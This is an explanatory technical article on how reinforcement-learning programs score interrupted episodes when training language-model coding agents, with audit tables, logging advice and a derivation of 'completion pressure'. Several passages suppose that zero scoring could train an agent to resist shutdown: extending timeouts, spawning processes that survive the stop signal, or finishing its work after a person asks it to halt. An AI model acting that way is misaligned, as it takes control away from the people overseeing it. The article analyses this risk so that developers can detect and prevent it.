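# Zero reward for interrupted episodes in the training of language-model agents

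## How agents are trained on task outcomes and why interruption matters

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools, reading the result of each action before it produces the next. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts tasks, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. One attempt, from the prompt to whatever ends it, is an episode (also called a rollout or trajectory). Some episodes stop before the agent has finished because it ran out of steps or time, a machine failed, or a person halted it. Training programs often give these interrupted episodes a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, which is convenient for engineers but may also teach the agent something about being stopped.

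### One episode of a coding agent

For example, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 72 billion parameters to fix bugs in public Python projects. One task came from DeepChem, a chemistry library. A user had reported that after replacing part of a dataset, the function for getting the dataset's size still returned the old size of ten rows instead of nine.

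The episode opens with a prompt that lists the available tools, followed by the text of the bug report. At each turn the model writes some reasoning and one command. A sandboxed copy of the project runs the command and returns the output, which is added to the text the model reads at the next turn. For the DeepChem bug, the agent could sensibly search for the faulty function, write a short script that reproduces the wrong size, edit the file and run the script again. The project's own fix added a single line. The agent ends the episode by issuing the command "submit". Automatic tests then remove a row from a ten-row dataset and check whether the reported size is nine. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for intermediate steps.

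Golubev and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows from the tenth turn onwards. In their first training stage, which had a limit of 40 turns, a fix submitted at turn 25 earned 0.5 instead of 1, and a failed attempt that used all 40 turns earned −1. Reinforcement learning raised the share of issues their agent solved in a single attempt from about 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. Many training programs omit the penalty, and the 1-or-0 reward is enough to show how the training works.

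### From reward to behaviour

At any moment the model's weights fix how likely it is to produce each possible action in each situation. This set of probabilities is the policy. The aim of training is to raise the average reward that the policy earns, which *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes as J = E[R] for agents that receive one reward when the interaction ends. A policy gradient is a method of doing this by changing the probabilities of the actions that the agent actually took. In its simplest form, as the online notes *Policy Gradient* give it, the rule is:

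∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

Here θ stands for the weights, π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ, and R for the reward of the whole episode. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The update makes every action in an episode more likely, in proportion to the reward that the episode earned. It therefore reinforces a useful search and a pointless detour equally if both occurred in the same successful episode. It takes many episodes to distinguish the actions that help from those that merely occurred alongside them, and Golubev and colleagues name this as a source of noisy updates in long tasks.

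Under this simple rule, an episode with reward 0 produces no update, because the rule multiplies each update by the reward. Failed behaviour becomes less likely only indirectly, as successful behaviour takes up more of the total probability. In practice, developers first subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from each reward. A baseline that does not depend on the episode's own actions makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average direction of learning. When the baseline is above zero, a reward of 0 becomes negative, and the update makes the actions in that episode less likely.

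A common choice of baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same task. The best-known method of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, came from an earlier paper called DeepSeekMath. It became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on a model that learned to reason by this method, with 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt i receives a group-relative advantage:

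Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose an agent attempts the DeepChem bug four times, submits a fix each time, and gets one right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Attempt | Outcome | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted, tests pass | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
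| 2 | Submitted, tests fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Submitted, tests fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Submitted, tests fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training makes the actions of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. The advantage of an attempt with zero reward depends on the other rewards in its group. If three attempts had succeeded and one had failed, the failure would have had an advantage of −1.73. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which only 46.5% of the groups of four contained both a success and a failure.

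The details vary between programs. Tang, Tao and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on another coding agent, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. A different approach trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from each point in an episode, and uses its predictions as the baseline. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Agentic RL*, reports that GRPO is the most common choice for agents, but that the developers of the model GLM-5.2 moved to a critic because very long episodes do not fit well into groups.

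### Endings and cut-offs

In the DeepChem example, the agent ended all four episodes itself. Reinforcement learning researchers have long distinguished such endings from cut-offs. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, calls an ending that depends on the state of the task a termination. The agent may have succeeded, failed, or otherwise reached the end of the task. A truncation is an ending imposed by a clock or counter when the episode could have continued. In the paper's example of a race, it does not matter that the car would crash just past the finishing line if the race ends there. But if only the recording ends there, the crash matters, and the agent should drive as though the race went on.

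Methods that estimate future reward can distinguish termination from truncation. They count future reward as zero after a termination, and after a truncation they use their own estimate of what the agent would still have earned. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common mistake to treat truncations as terminations. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, using the estimate at each cut-off, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

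They also describe tasks with a real limit, where the agent has to do as well as it can within a fixed time. Running out of time is then a true ending, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. Developers have to judge which description fits their coding agent. If a customer wants a fix within a set budget, an agent that overruns has failed. But the limit may exist only to save resources during training. Tang, Tao and colleagues allowed 60 turns in training, to limit the resources used to collect episodes, and 150 in the final evaluation. An attempt cut off at turn 60 might have succeeded under the evaluation limit.

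When an agent gets a single reward at the end of an episode, a cut-off episode can easily receive the same reward as a failed one. A cut-off episode contains no submission to test, so the simplest code gives it a 0. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training coding agents, sets the reward to the score of the patch (the proposed code change) if the agent submitted it successfully, and to 0 otherwise. A reader of the reward log can't tell whether a patch failed its tests or was never tested. To distinguish these cases, the program must also record the stop condition, which is the reason the episode ended.

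Giving interrupted episodes zero reward can discard a lot of information. Early in the reinforcement learning of *SWE-Master*, limits cut off about 20% of episodes. In these episodes, the agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting anything, and received zero reward. When the developers tested the code as the agent had left it, they found that about 24.3% of the cut-off episodes had resolved the issue.

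Other programs already avoid counting a missing result as a failure, at least when the infrastructure is at fault. *ExecCritic* (2026) gives an advantage of 0 to an episode whose final test could not run, because a missing test result does not show that the patch is wrong. An advantage of 0 leaves the agent's behaviour as it was, whereas a reward of 0 usually discourages it. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) likewise leaves evaluations unscored when the infrastructure fails. Developers can do something similar for episodes that hit step or time limits by leaving them out of the update, which is called masking. The training library rLLM has a filter for over-long episodes, but it is off by default.

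### What a zero might teach

The completion probability, c, is the chance that an episode ends without interruption. The reward if completed, m, is the average reward of completed episodes, and the reward if interrupted, k, is the average reward of interrupted ones. Zero scoring sets k to 0. If the *SWE-Master* developers had given full credit for the working code in their interrupted episodes, k would have been about 0.24.

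Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, limits cut off 20 of the attempts, and half of the other 80 succeed. Then the completion rate c is 0.8, the success rate among completed attempts m is 0.5, and the average reward is 0.4. If the agent gets better at the work and 48 of the 80 completed attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.48. If limits instead cut off only 10 attempts and half of the remaining 90 succeed, the average rises to 0.45 with no gain in skill. A policy gradient reinforces both kinds of change because it acts only on the reward, which does not depend on how the agent came to finish.

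Developers often want this. An agent that stops rewriting its tests and submits its fix has raised c in a useful way. But an agent with access to a command line might also raise c by lengthening a timeout or starting a process that survives the signal meant to end it. It might read a message from a person asking it to halt and carry on until it had submitted. If being stopped always scores the same as failing, and such behaviour makes stopping less likely, training will favour it for the same reason it favours good debugging. This can happen without the agent wanting to keep running or anyone intending the result.

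Zero scoring can directly teach an agent to avoid interruption only if interruptions occur in training and the agent can affect them. If a hardware fault destroys one episode in ten regardless of what the agent does, every strategy loses a tenth of its average reward and their ranking stays the same, so on average the fault gives the agent no reason to behave differently. And if nobody sends a stop request during training, the agent can't earn reward by ignoring one. Any resistance to such requests would have to carry over from something else the agent learned, such as finishing before a time limit, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

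Step limits usually meet both conditions, because the agent's own choices determine how many turns it uses. Pardo and colleagues observe the same thing in simple control tasks, where the chance of hitting the time limit in a given state depends on how the agent behaves. A human stop may meet neither condition, because it may never occur in training or may take effect at once, whatever the agent does. The theory of safe interruptibility concerns when interruptions during learning don't teach an agent to avoid or seek them, which depends partly on the learning algorithm.

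Someone who can estimate c, m and k, and who knows what the agent could do about being stopped, can decide how long episodes in a new training run may last, whether an interrupted episode should earn 0, earn something else or be left out of the update, and whether to include stop requests in training with their own reward. For an existing agent, they can judge from the training records whether resisting a stop could ever have increased its reward, and choose tests that would reveal such resistance.

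## Listing what cuts episodes short and how each case is scored

Estimating c, m and k requires a record of why each episode ended, so the first step is to audit the stop conditions. Someone who knows the training code lists every point where the program can halt an agent's work, and notes who or what causes each halt, whether the agent can foresee or affect it, and how the episode is then scored. Finding the score can require checking more than one part of the program, because one part may assign a reward and another may remove the episode just before the update.

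The table gives the usual cases. "Left out" means that the episode does not enter the training update.

| What halts the work | Cause | Can the agent foresee or affect it? | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Preset counter | Yes, its choices decide how many turns it uses | 0, or left out |
| Token budget or full context window | Preset counter, or the most text the model can read | Yes, through long reasoning and large tool outputs | 0, or left out |
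| Wall-clock timeout | Clock | Partly, since machine load also matters | 0, or left out |
| Tool timeout | Clock on a single command | Yes, and it can try another command | None, the episode continues |
| Malformed output | Format rule in the training program | Yes | 0 or −1 |
| Sandbox failure | Machine, network, or sometimes the agent's own commands | Usually not | Retry, then 0 or left out |
| Grader failure | Broken tests or a failed evaluator | Usually not | Retry, then 0 or left out |
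| Too many model updates since the start | Training schedule | It cannot foresee this, but long episodes run more risk | Left out |
| Cancellation to save compute | Scheduling rule | Barely | Left out |
| Pause that later resumes | Scheduler | No | None, the episode continues |
| Stop request | Person or overseer | Yes, it reads the request and may be able to ignore it | Often no rule, so 0 if the work is unfinished |

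### Limits on turns, tokens and time

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full scoring rules for two coding agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. An episode ended at 100 turns, 131,072 tokens or 90 minutes, whichever came first, and a single response could use up to 32,768 tokens. Which limit an agent reaches first depends on how it works. An agent that takes all 100 turns can average about 1,300 tokens and 54 seconds per turn, but four responses of the maximum length would use up all the tokens.

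They changed the scoring between their earlier runs and their main ones:

| How the episode ended | Earlier runs | Main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call or empty reasoning | 0 | −1 |
| Submission without the exact required command | 0 | −1 |
| A single response cut off midway | 0 | −1 |
| Repetitive looping | 0 | −1, but the detectors were off |
| Turns, tokens, context or time ran out | 0 | 0 |
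| Agent submitted its work | 1 or 0, from the tests | 1 or 0, from the tests |

Liu and colleagues argue that a malformed command on turn three and a real attempt that runs out of turns are different failures. The malformed command provides no evidence about whether the agent could have fixed the bug, and a 0 would penalise it no more than an honest failure. An agent that ran out of turns did try, and they thought a score below 0 would discourage exploration. Scoring the malformed command −1 matters most in runs that also penalise length, where quitting early could otherwise score better than a long failure.

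The −1 also changes how a 0 affects training. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a task run out of turns and the eighth ends with a malformed command. If all eight earn 0, the model learns nothing from the group. If the malformed attempt earns −1, the average falls to −0.125. Liu and colleagues subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so each of the seven cut-off attempts gets an advantage of +0.125, and training makes their actions slightly more likely.

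The −1 can also lower k. If limits stop 15 episodes and 5 more end mid-response, k is −0.25 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues use "truncation" only for the cut-off response, so anyone comparing logs between programs should check what the label covers.

In training, they also require the agent to submit its work explicitly, but in evaluation they run the tests whether or not it has submitted. An agent that fixes the bug but runs out of turns before submitting therefore fails in training and passes in evaluation. The *SWE-Master* developers found the same kind of episode among those that had received zero reward.

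Public training programs also differ in how they handle malformed output. Liu and colleagues ran 13 malformed turns through the code of four programs. All four still executed most of the malformed commands that applied to them, often after silently repairing them. When they found no usable command, Prime-RL and slime ended the episode and graded the code as it stood, while SkyRL and miles sent the agent an error message and let it continue.

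### Halts within an episode

Some limits stop one piece of work without ending the episode. Liu and colleagues end any command that runs for more than 60 seconds. The agent can then run fewer tests or start the slow process in the background. A tool timeout has no score of its own, but it uses up a turn and a minute of the episode's time. Training can easily teach an agent to get around this kind of limit, because the agent may hit many timeouts in one episode and find out immediately whether a workaround succeeded.

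Pauses are usually invisible to the agent. Liu and colleagues update the model during episodes. The servers then reprocess the text so far with the new weights, and the episode continues. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba uses to train agents on tasks lasting hours. The system switches processors between running episodes and training the model. When a processor switches, the system cancels any model calls in progress on it and repeats them on another machine, while the agent's files and running commands stay where they are.

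The system works this way because it has no general way to save a live episode and resume it later. If a model call went unanswered, the agent's software could stall or time out for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions. In the log, a failed pause might look like any other timeout.

An interruption can also affect only part of an agent's work. In one episode Wang and colleagues examine, the main agent handed parts of a software project to sub-agents, which are separate conversations with the same model. An interruption stopped one sub-agent early, and the main agent later started another attempt at that part. The reward depends on the final project files, so the interrupted sub-agent gets no score of its own. But the notice of the interruption stays in the text the main agent reads, and if the episode succeeds, training reinforces the decision to restart the work.

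### Failed sandboxes and missing scores

Wang and colleagues distinguish a valid zero, where an evaluator examined the agent's work and found it deserved nothing, from a missing assessment, where a machine or the evaluator failed. They hold, as *ExecCritic* does, that a program should not count a missing result as a failure.

When an episode ends, the evaluator scores whatever files the agent left behind, even after a timeout, so unfinished work can earn partial credit. If the evaluator fails, the system can run it again on the same files until the episode's overall time budget runs out. An episode that still has no valid score is not used in training.

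In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 122 billion parameters to build software projects from written specifications. The average episode lasted 1.93 hours. The agent's own time limit stopped 6.25% of episodes, but these were still scored and used for training. Another 0.87% used up the overall budget without a valid score, and the system discarded them.

The distinction depends partly on the agent's behaviour, because a longer episode leaves less time to repeat a failed evaluation. Discarding was much more common with Alibaba's larger Qwen 3.8 model, even though the developers had extended the time limit. For 38.2% of the tasks with complete timing records, the longest attempt ended when it used up the overall budget. A rule meant for faulty equipment can therefore discard many of the longest episodes.

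The one exception is a failure that leaves nothing to assess, such as when the sandbox's software image does not download. The system then inserts a dummy episode with a reward of 0. The dummy contains no actions to discourage, but it can still affect the rest of the group. Suppose 8 of 15 real attempts succeed, for an average of 0.53. If a dummy zero counts as the sixteenth attempt, the average falls to 0.50, and every real attempt looks slightly better by comparison. Wang and colleagues describe such failures as rare.

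Sandbox failures sometimes depend on the agent. Sandbox errors ended 0.13% and 0.14% of episodes in two of Liu and colleagues' training runs, but 7.7% in a third, which tested a change to the prompt or tools. They did not establish the cause, and the runs differed in length, but a fifty-fold difference is worth investigating before treating these failures as random.

An agent with a command line can cause some interruptions itself. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, the training guide for its model Nemotron 3 Super, describes sandboxes that share memory with the host machine. A watchdog program monitors memory use and kills runaway processes. Another safeguard blocks commands such as "killall" and "pkill", which an agent could use to shut down the training program or the servers running the model.

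A faulty grader can give a 0 that looks the same as one for a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose official tests need internet access, and removed them from their evaluation. In a sandbox without internet access, these tests time out whatever the agent submits. In a training set, every attempt at such a task would score 0. Running the tests on a known correct solution, under the same restrictions that the agent faces, can identify these tasks.

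### Episodes dropped before the update

Programs that train on long tasks often update the model while episodes are running. By the time an episode finishes, older versions of the model may have chosen many of its actions. Liu and colleagues set a maximum age, in updates, and drop anything older.

In one run with a maximum age of four updates, the program dropped 27 episodes per update. The software had spread the work unevenly across six servers, and one had 186 requests at once while others had 8. After Liu and colleagues assigned episodes to the least busy server and capped the load on each, the number of dropped episodes fell to 0.8 per update, and the average time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6.

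Such drops mainly affect slow episodes, because more updates occur while they run. At one update every 11.6 minutes, an episode that used its full 90 minutes would span nearly eight updates. A maximum age of four updates therefore acts as a time limit of around 50 minutes, well below the official 90. The agent cannot see this limit, which changes whenever the training hardware speeds up or slows down.

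Grouping causes more episodes to be dropped. The program needs the rewards of all eight attempts to compute their advantages, so it has to wait for the slowest one. If that attempt takes too long, the program drops all eight, including short ones that finished early. Liu and colleagues later allowed a maximum age of eight updates. In a comparison using an earlier configuration, this reduced the share of dropped episodes from 1.8% to 0.1%. In a separate comparison, accuracy stayed about the same.

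Training neither discourages nor reinforces the actions in a dropped episode, even if the agent solved the task. If training keeps dropping slow successes, the model learns mostly from quick ones.

Developers may also cancel episodes to save computing time. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) trained an agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with eight attempts at each task and at most 30 steps per attempt. At step 10, their program compared the actions in the eight attempts. If the sequences were almost identical, it cancelled the attempts still running and left the whole group out of the update. Attempts that proceed alike tend to earn equal rewards, so such a group would probably have taught the model nothing.

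In a test on 100 groups, the rule cancelled 20, and 19 of these would have ended with equal rewards. With the rule, training took 10.7% less time on average over four repetitions. In a separate sample, Zhai and Wang found that the rule correctly picked out 17 groups, and in 7 of them every attempt would have succeeded, so a log that counted cancelled episodes as failures would understate how well the agent was doing.

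### Stop requests

Liu and colleagues' list of stop conditions does not include a person's request to halt. When a program has no rule for such requests, the score depends on which other rule the agent's response triggers. Under their main rules, an agent that stopped at once and submitted half-finished work would likely earn 0. An agent that replied in plain words that it had stopped, without calling a tool, would probably break the format rules and earn −1. An agent that ignored the request and finished the fix would earn 1.

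Nobody chose this ranking, and it has no effect unless stop requests occur in training. Developers would need to check separately whether they do. They can see how their own program would score each response by sending a stop request in a few trial episodes and reading the recorded rewards.

### Published settings and library defaults

The following table compares two published training recipes with the defaults of two open libraries.

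| Source | Turn limit | Time limit | Token limit | Leaves over-long episodes out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super | 200 | 3,600 seconds | 196,608 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 5,400 seconds | 131,072 | No |
| rLLM defaults | 20 | None | Depends on the training backend | No |
| TRL defaults | None | None | 256 per completion | No |

The Nemotron settings apply to the stage where the agent works on complete software tasks. An agent that used all 200 turns would have to average 18 seconds per turn to stay within the one-hour limit, so slow commands could easily make it run out of time before it runs out of turns. The guide lists "overlong filtering" as enabled. Anyone reusing the recipe would need to check the code to see whether this covers episodes stopped by the turn and time limits, or only those that ran out of tokens.

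rLLM also offers finer control, which it calls compact filtering, a method that the developers of the coding agent DeepSWE used. It is off by default. Once it is on, the preset switches leave out episodes that exceeded a length or turn limit, timed out or hit an error. Episodes with an unknown reason for ending stay in the update. If a person killed an episode and the program did not recognise the cause, the episode could therefore still count as a failure.

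TRL, Hugging Face's general training library, limits each completion to 256 tokens by default, according to the *TRL documentation*. That limit is far too short for most coding tasks. A separate setting masks cut-off completions, but it is off by default, according to Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*. With both defaults, a cut-off completion stays in the update with whatever reward the developer's scoring function returns. If that function looks for a final answer and finds none, the reward will usually be 0.

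The library also lets a scoring function return "None" instead of a number, and the trainer then ignores that function for that episode. Hugging Face intends this for training on several kinds of task, where not every function applies to every task. A developer who uses it for grader failures should test what happens when no other function returns a score.

Other libraries make the choice more explicit. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference page for its training library, lists overlong filtering as an optional setting, along with separate advantages for invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning. Prime Intellect, the company behind Prime-RL, lets developers cap turns, time and output tokens for each agent. Auditors therefore cannot tell from a recipe's name how it scores interruptions, and need the configuration file from the run itself.

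### What to log

For every episode that starts, the log should record:

- the task, and the version of the model at the start and at the end
- the turns, tokens and seconds used
- the stop condition, and any retries
- whether the grader ran, and what it returned
- the final reward, and whether the episode entered the update

The count has to include every episode that started, because dropped episodes may never reach the training batch. Suppose 100 episodes start, the program drops 15 midway for being too old, a turn limit stops 10, and 75 finish. The completion probability is 0.75, but calculating it from only the 85 episodes in the training data would give 0.88.

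From this log, developers can calculate the rate of each stop condition and follow it over time. Liu and colleagues show why developers need these rates as well as the average reward. In a test of SkyRL's published recipe, the reward suddenly fell to 36%, and the share of episodes in which the agent submitted anything fell from 96% to 61%, so much of the drop came from episodes that ended without a submission. They also retested their own 4-billion-parameter model on tasks it had mastered and no longer practised. Over 150 further updates, the number of episodes ended by malformed or cut-off output on one set of tasks rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. The average reward on those tasks fell from 0.95 to 0.85, partly because of malformed output.

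Interruption rates should also be reported by task, because the same overall rate can have very different effects. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and a time limit stops 10% of all attempts. If the 80 interrupted attempts all come from ten very slow tasks, every attempt in those groups earns 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If they are spread over 80 groups that also contain successes, each interrupted attempt has a negative advantage, and training discourages whatever the agent did in it.

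Breaking down interruptions by episode length helps show whether the agent or the machine caused them. A timeout after 20 turns suggests slow commands or an overloaded server, while a timeout after 95 turns suggests an agent that keeps working without submitting. For episodes dropped because of their age, the log should record the length of each attempt and of the slowest attempt in its group, since a short episode may have been dropped only because another was slow.

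## Calculating how strongly a zero pushes against interruption

The values of c, m and k from a log are enough to calculate how much reward an agent gains by completing more of its episodes. This calculation follows from the definitions of the three quantities and does not come from a published paper.

### Splitting the average reward

Completed episodes, a share c of the total, earn m on average and the rest earn k, so the average reward over all episodes is:

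J = c·m + (1 − c)·k

A training update changes the agent's behaviour slightly, and with it c, m and k. Call these small changes dc, dm and dk. By the product rule, the first term changes by c·dm + m·dc and the second by (1 − c)·dk − k·dc. Together they give:

dJ = c·dm + (1 − c)·dk + (m − k)·dc

An agent can therefore raise its average reward by doing better in the episodes it completes, by earning more in the interrupted ones, or by completing more of them. The factor on the last term, m − k, is the completion pressure. Zero scoring fixes k at 0, which leaves:

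dJ = c·dm + m·dc

The completion pressure is then m. If an agent completes 80% of its episodes and half of those succeed, raising the completion rate by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the average reward, while raising the success rate among completed episodes by one percentage point adds 0.008.

The pressure grows as the agent improves. An agent that solves 5% of the tasks it finishes has little to gain from finishing more. If it later solves 70%, the same rise in c adds 14 times as much expected reward under the same scoring rule. A score below zero for interrupted episodes would increase the pressure further, because a rise in c would then be multiplied by more than m.

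The possible gain also depends on how often episodes are interrupted. Completing every episode would raise J from c·m to m, a gain of (1 − c)·m. If m is 0.5, the gain is 0.1 when limits stop 20% of episodes and 0.005 when they stop 1%.

The term m·dc gives the gain in J if the additional completed episodes succeed at the average rate, m. But limits tend to stop attempts at harder tasks, so these episodes may succeed less often. Suppose an agent completes 90 episodes out of 100 instead of 80, and only 2 of the extra 10 succeed. Then 42 of the 90 succeed, and m falls from 0.5 to 0.467. Because dm is negative, J rises from 0.40 to only 0.42, instead of the 0.45 it would reach if m stayed at 0.5.

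To judge how strongly an agent is pushed to get past a particular limit, developers therefore need the success rate of the episodes that limit would have stopped. For the *SWE-Master* agent, the working code already present in cut-off episodes suggests a rate of roughly 0.24, the average reward it would have earned by submitting just before the limit.

### A group of eight attempts

Training estimates the direction of improvement from sampled episodes instead of calculating dJ directly. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Four attempts pass the tests, two end with a fix that fails, and a time limit stops the other two. The mean reward is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 from the mean.

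| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted, tests pass | 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Submitted, tests fail | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Stopped by the time limit | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The interrupted attempts get exactly the same advantage as the failed ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for any group whose rewards are all 0 or 1. If n of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, and the update is:

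update = standard deviation × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the rest)

An attempt's direction is the change to the model's weights that would make that attempt more likely. In the example, the two interrupted attempts supply half of "the rest".

All the actions in an episode share its advantage, so when a time limit ends the episode just before the agent submits a correct fix, the zero reward also discourages the search that found the bug. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning, describes the same problem for over-long answers, where sound reasoning can be penalized purely for its length, and calls it reward noise.

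### From a low score to a tendency

An advantage of −1 on an interrupted attempt does not by itself teach the agent to avoid interruption. For a habit to grow, it has to be more common in the episodes that training reinforces than in those it discourages. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that anyone can read off the prompt and the output, the equation is:

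change in the average trait = Cov(ω, x)

Here x measures how strongly an episode shows the trait, and ω is the episode's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the episodes that became more likely tend to show the trait.

An agent may have a habit of running slow tests as a background process, where the timeout on a single command cannot stop them. Suppose two of the four successful attempts do this, along with one failed and one interrupted attempt. If reinforcement is roughly proportional to advantage, the total for the habit is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so training leaves the habit unchanged even though it discourages the interrupted attempt. If instead three successful attempts and one failed attempt show the habit, and neither interrupted attempt does, the total is 3 − 1 = 2 and the habit grows.

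A habit can grow in this way even if it does nothing to prevent interruption. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Zero scoring could similarly strengthen any habit that happens to be common in the attempts that finish in time.

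### Interruptions that strike at random

If hardware faults destroy one attempt in five regardless of what the agent does, c is 0.8 for every strategy, so dc is 0 and dJ is 0.8·dm. The average training update therefore has the same direction as it would without the faults, but is a fifth smaller.

Interrupted attempts still get negative advantages, but their effects on the agent cancel out over many groups. Each attempt's contribution to the update is its advantage multiplied by its direction. Once a fault has struck, the attempt earns 0 whatever the agent did, so its advantage depends only on the other attempts' rewards. Its direction averages to zero over everything the agent might have done, because probabilities add up to 1 and making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The product therefore also averages to zero. A single fault may discourage a careful search or a careless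 one, but neither kind gains in the long run. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change this, because with the interrupted attempt's reward fixed at 0, the standard deviation also depends only on the other attempts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a closely related case, in which a grader sometimes marks correct solutions as wrong. A random interruption has the same effect on an attempt that would have succeeded. In their analysis, whether the model improves or gets worse depends on the share of correct solutions that earn a reward, minus the share of wrong solutions that do. As long as this difference is positive, training reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect grader, but more slowly. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, and its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell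 when it was negative. In the hardware example, the difference is 0.8 − 0, assuming the tests are otherwise reliable.

Late in training, learning can slow by more than the 20% loss of strength would imply. In Rad and colleagues' idealised model with a perfect grader, the error rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of updates, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many updates in total. If some correct solutions earn nothing, the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so halving it takes twice as many.

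Random faults are especially disruptive on easy tasks. If an agent would have solved a task in all eight attempts, it would normally learn nothing from the group. If a fault interrupts one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that ordinary failures likewise become rarer and carry larger negative advantages as accuracy rises. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that when a developer deliberately adds zero-reward samples to a group of successes, every success gets a positive advantage that grows with the number of zeros. A random fault has the same effect by accident, and it can dominate a single update even though the pushes from random faults cancel over time.

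On hard tasks, random faults turn some of the few successes into failures. An agent that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has no successes in 43% of groups of eight attempts. If faults lower its success rate to 8%, that share rises to 51%.

### A fixed risk at every step

The cancellation fails if the agent's behaviour changes the chance of interruption, even when every individual fault is random. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of a fault that ends the episode. An attempt of t steps then completes with probability 0.99 to the power t. Compare a quick approach to a task with a more careful one:

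| | Quick approach | Careful approach |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate if completed | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of completing | 82% | 55% |
| Average reward under zero scoring | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Training favours the quick approach, even though it produces worse work. The two approaches would earn the same at a risk of about 0.4% per step, and the careful one would earn more at any lower risk. The agent cannot prevent or predict any particular fault, but it can reduce its exposure to faults by taking fewer steps. The same would happen if a person stopped episodes at random moments. Developers therefore need to know whether c differs between the agent's strategies, even if individual interruptions look random.

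### Groups in which every attempt earns zero

If a time limit stops all eight attempts, every advantage is 0, as in any group with equal rewards. The group therefore does not train the agent to avoid the time limit.

The same is true if some attempts failed their tests and limits stopped the rest. Bay and Yearick give the probability that all the rewards in a group are equal as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that a single attempt earns 1. Under zero scoring, p is the task's c·m. Suppose a limit stops 90% of the attempts at a slow task, and half of the others succeed. Then p is 0.05, and 66% of groups of eight contain no success. In 43% of groups, the limit stops every attempt.

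This happens often when limits are strict. In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems concisely, cutting off answers at 4,096 tokens or sooner. Early in training, more than half of the groups contained only zeros, but the share gradually fell. In their household tasks, Zhai and Wang found that 25 of 100 groups contained only failures and 14 contained only successes.

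These groups also weaken the rest of the update. The program averages over every attempt in the batch, so if 40% of attempts have an advantage of 0, the others count for only 60% as much. When Zhai and Wang reduced the share of such attempts from about 40% to 28%, the size of the update grew by a factor of 1.16. The *DAPO* recipe removes these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. As a side effect, it drops groups in which no attempt got past a limit but keeps groups in which a few did at full strength.

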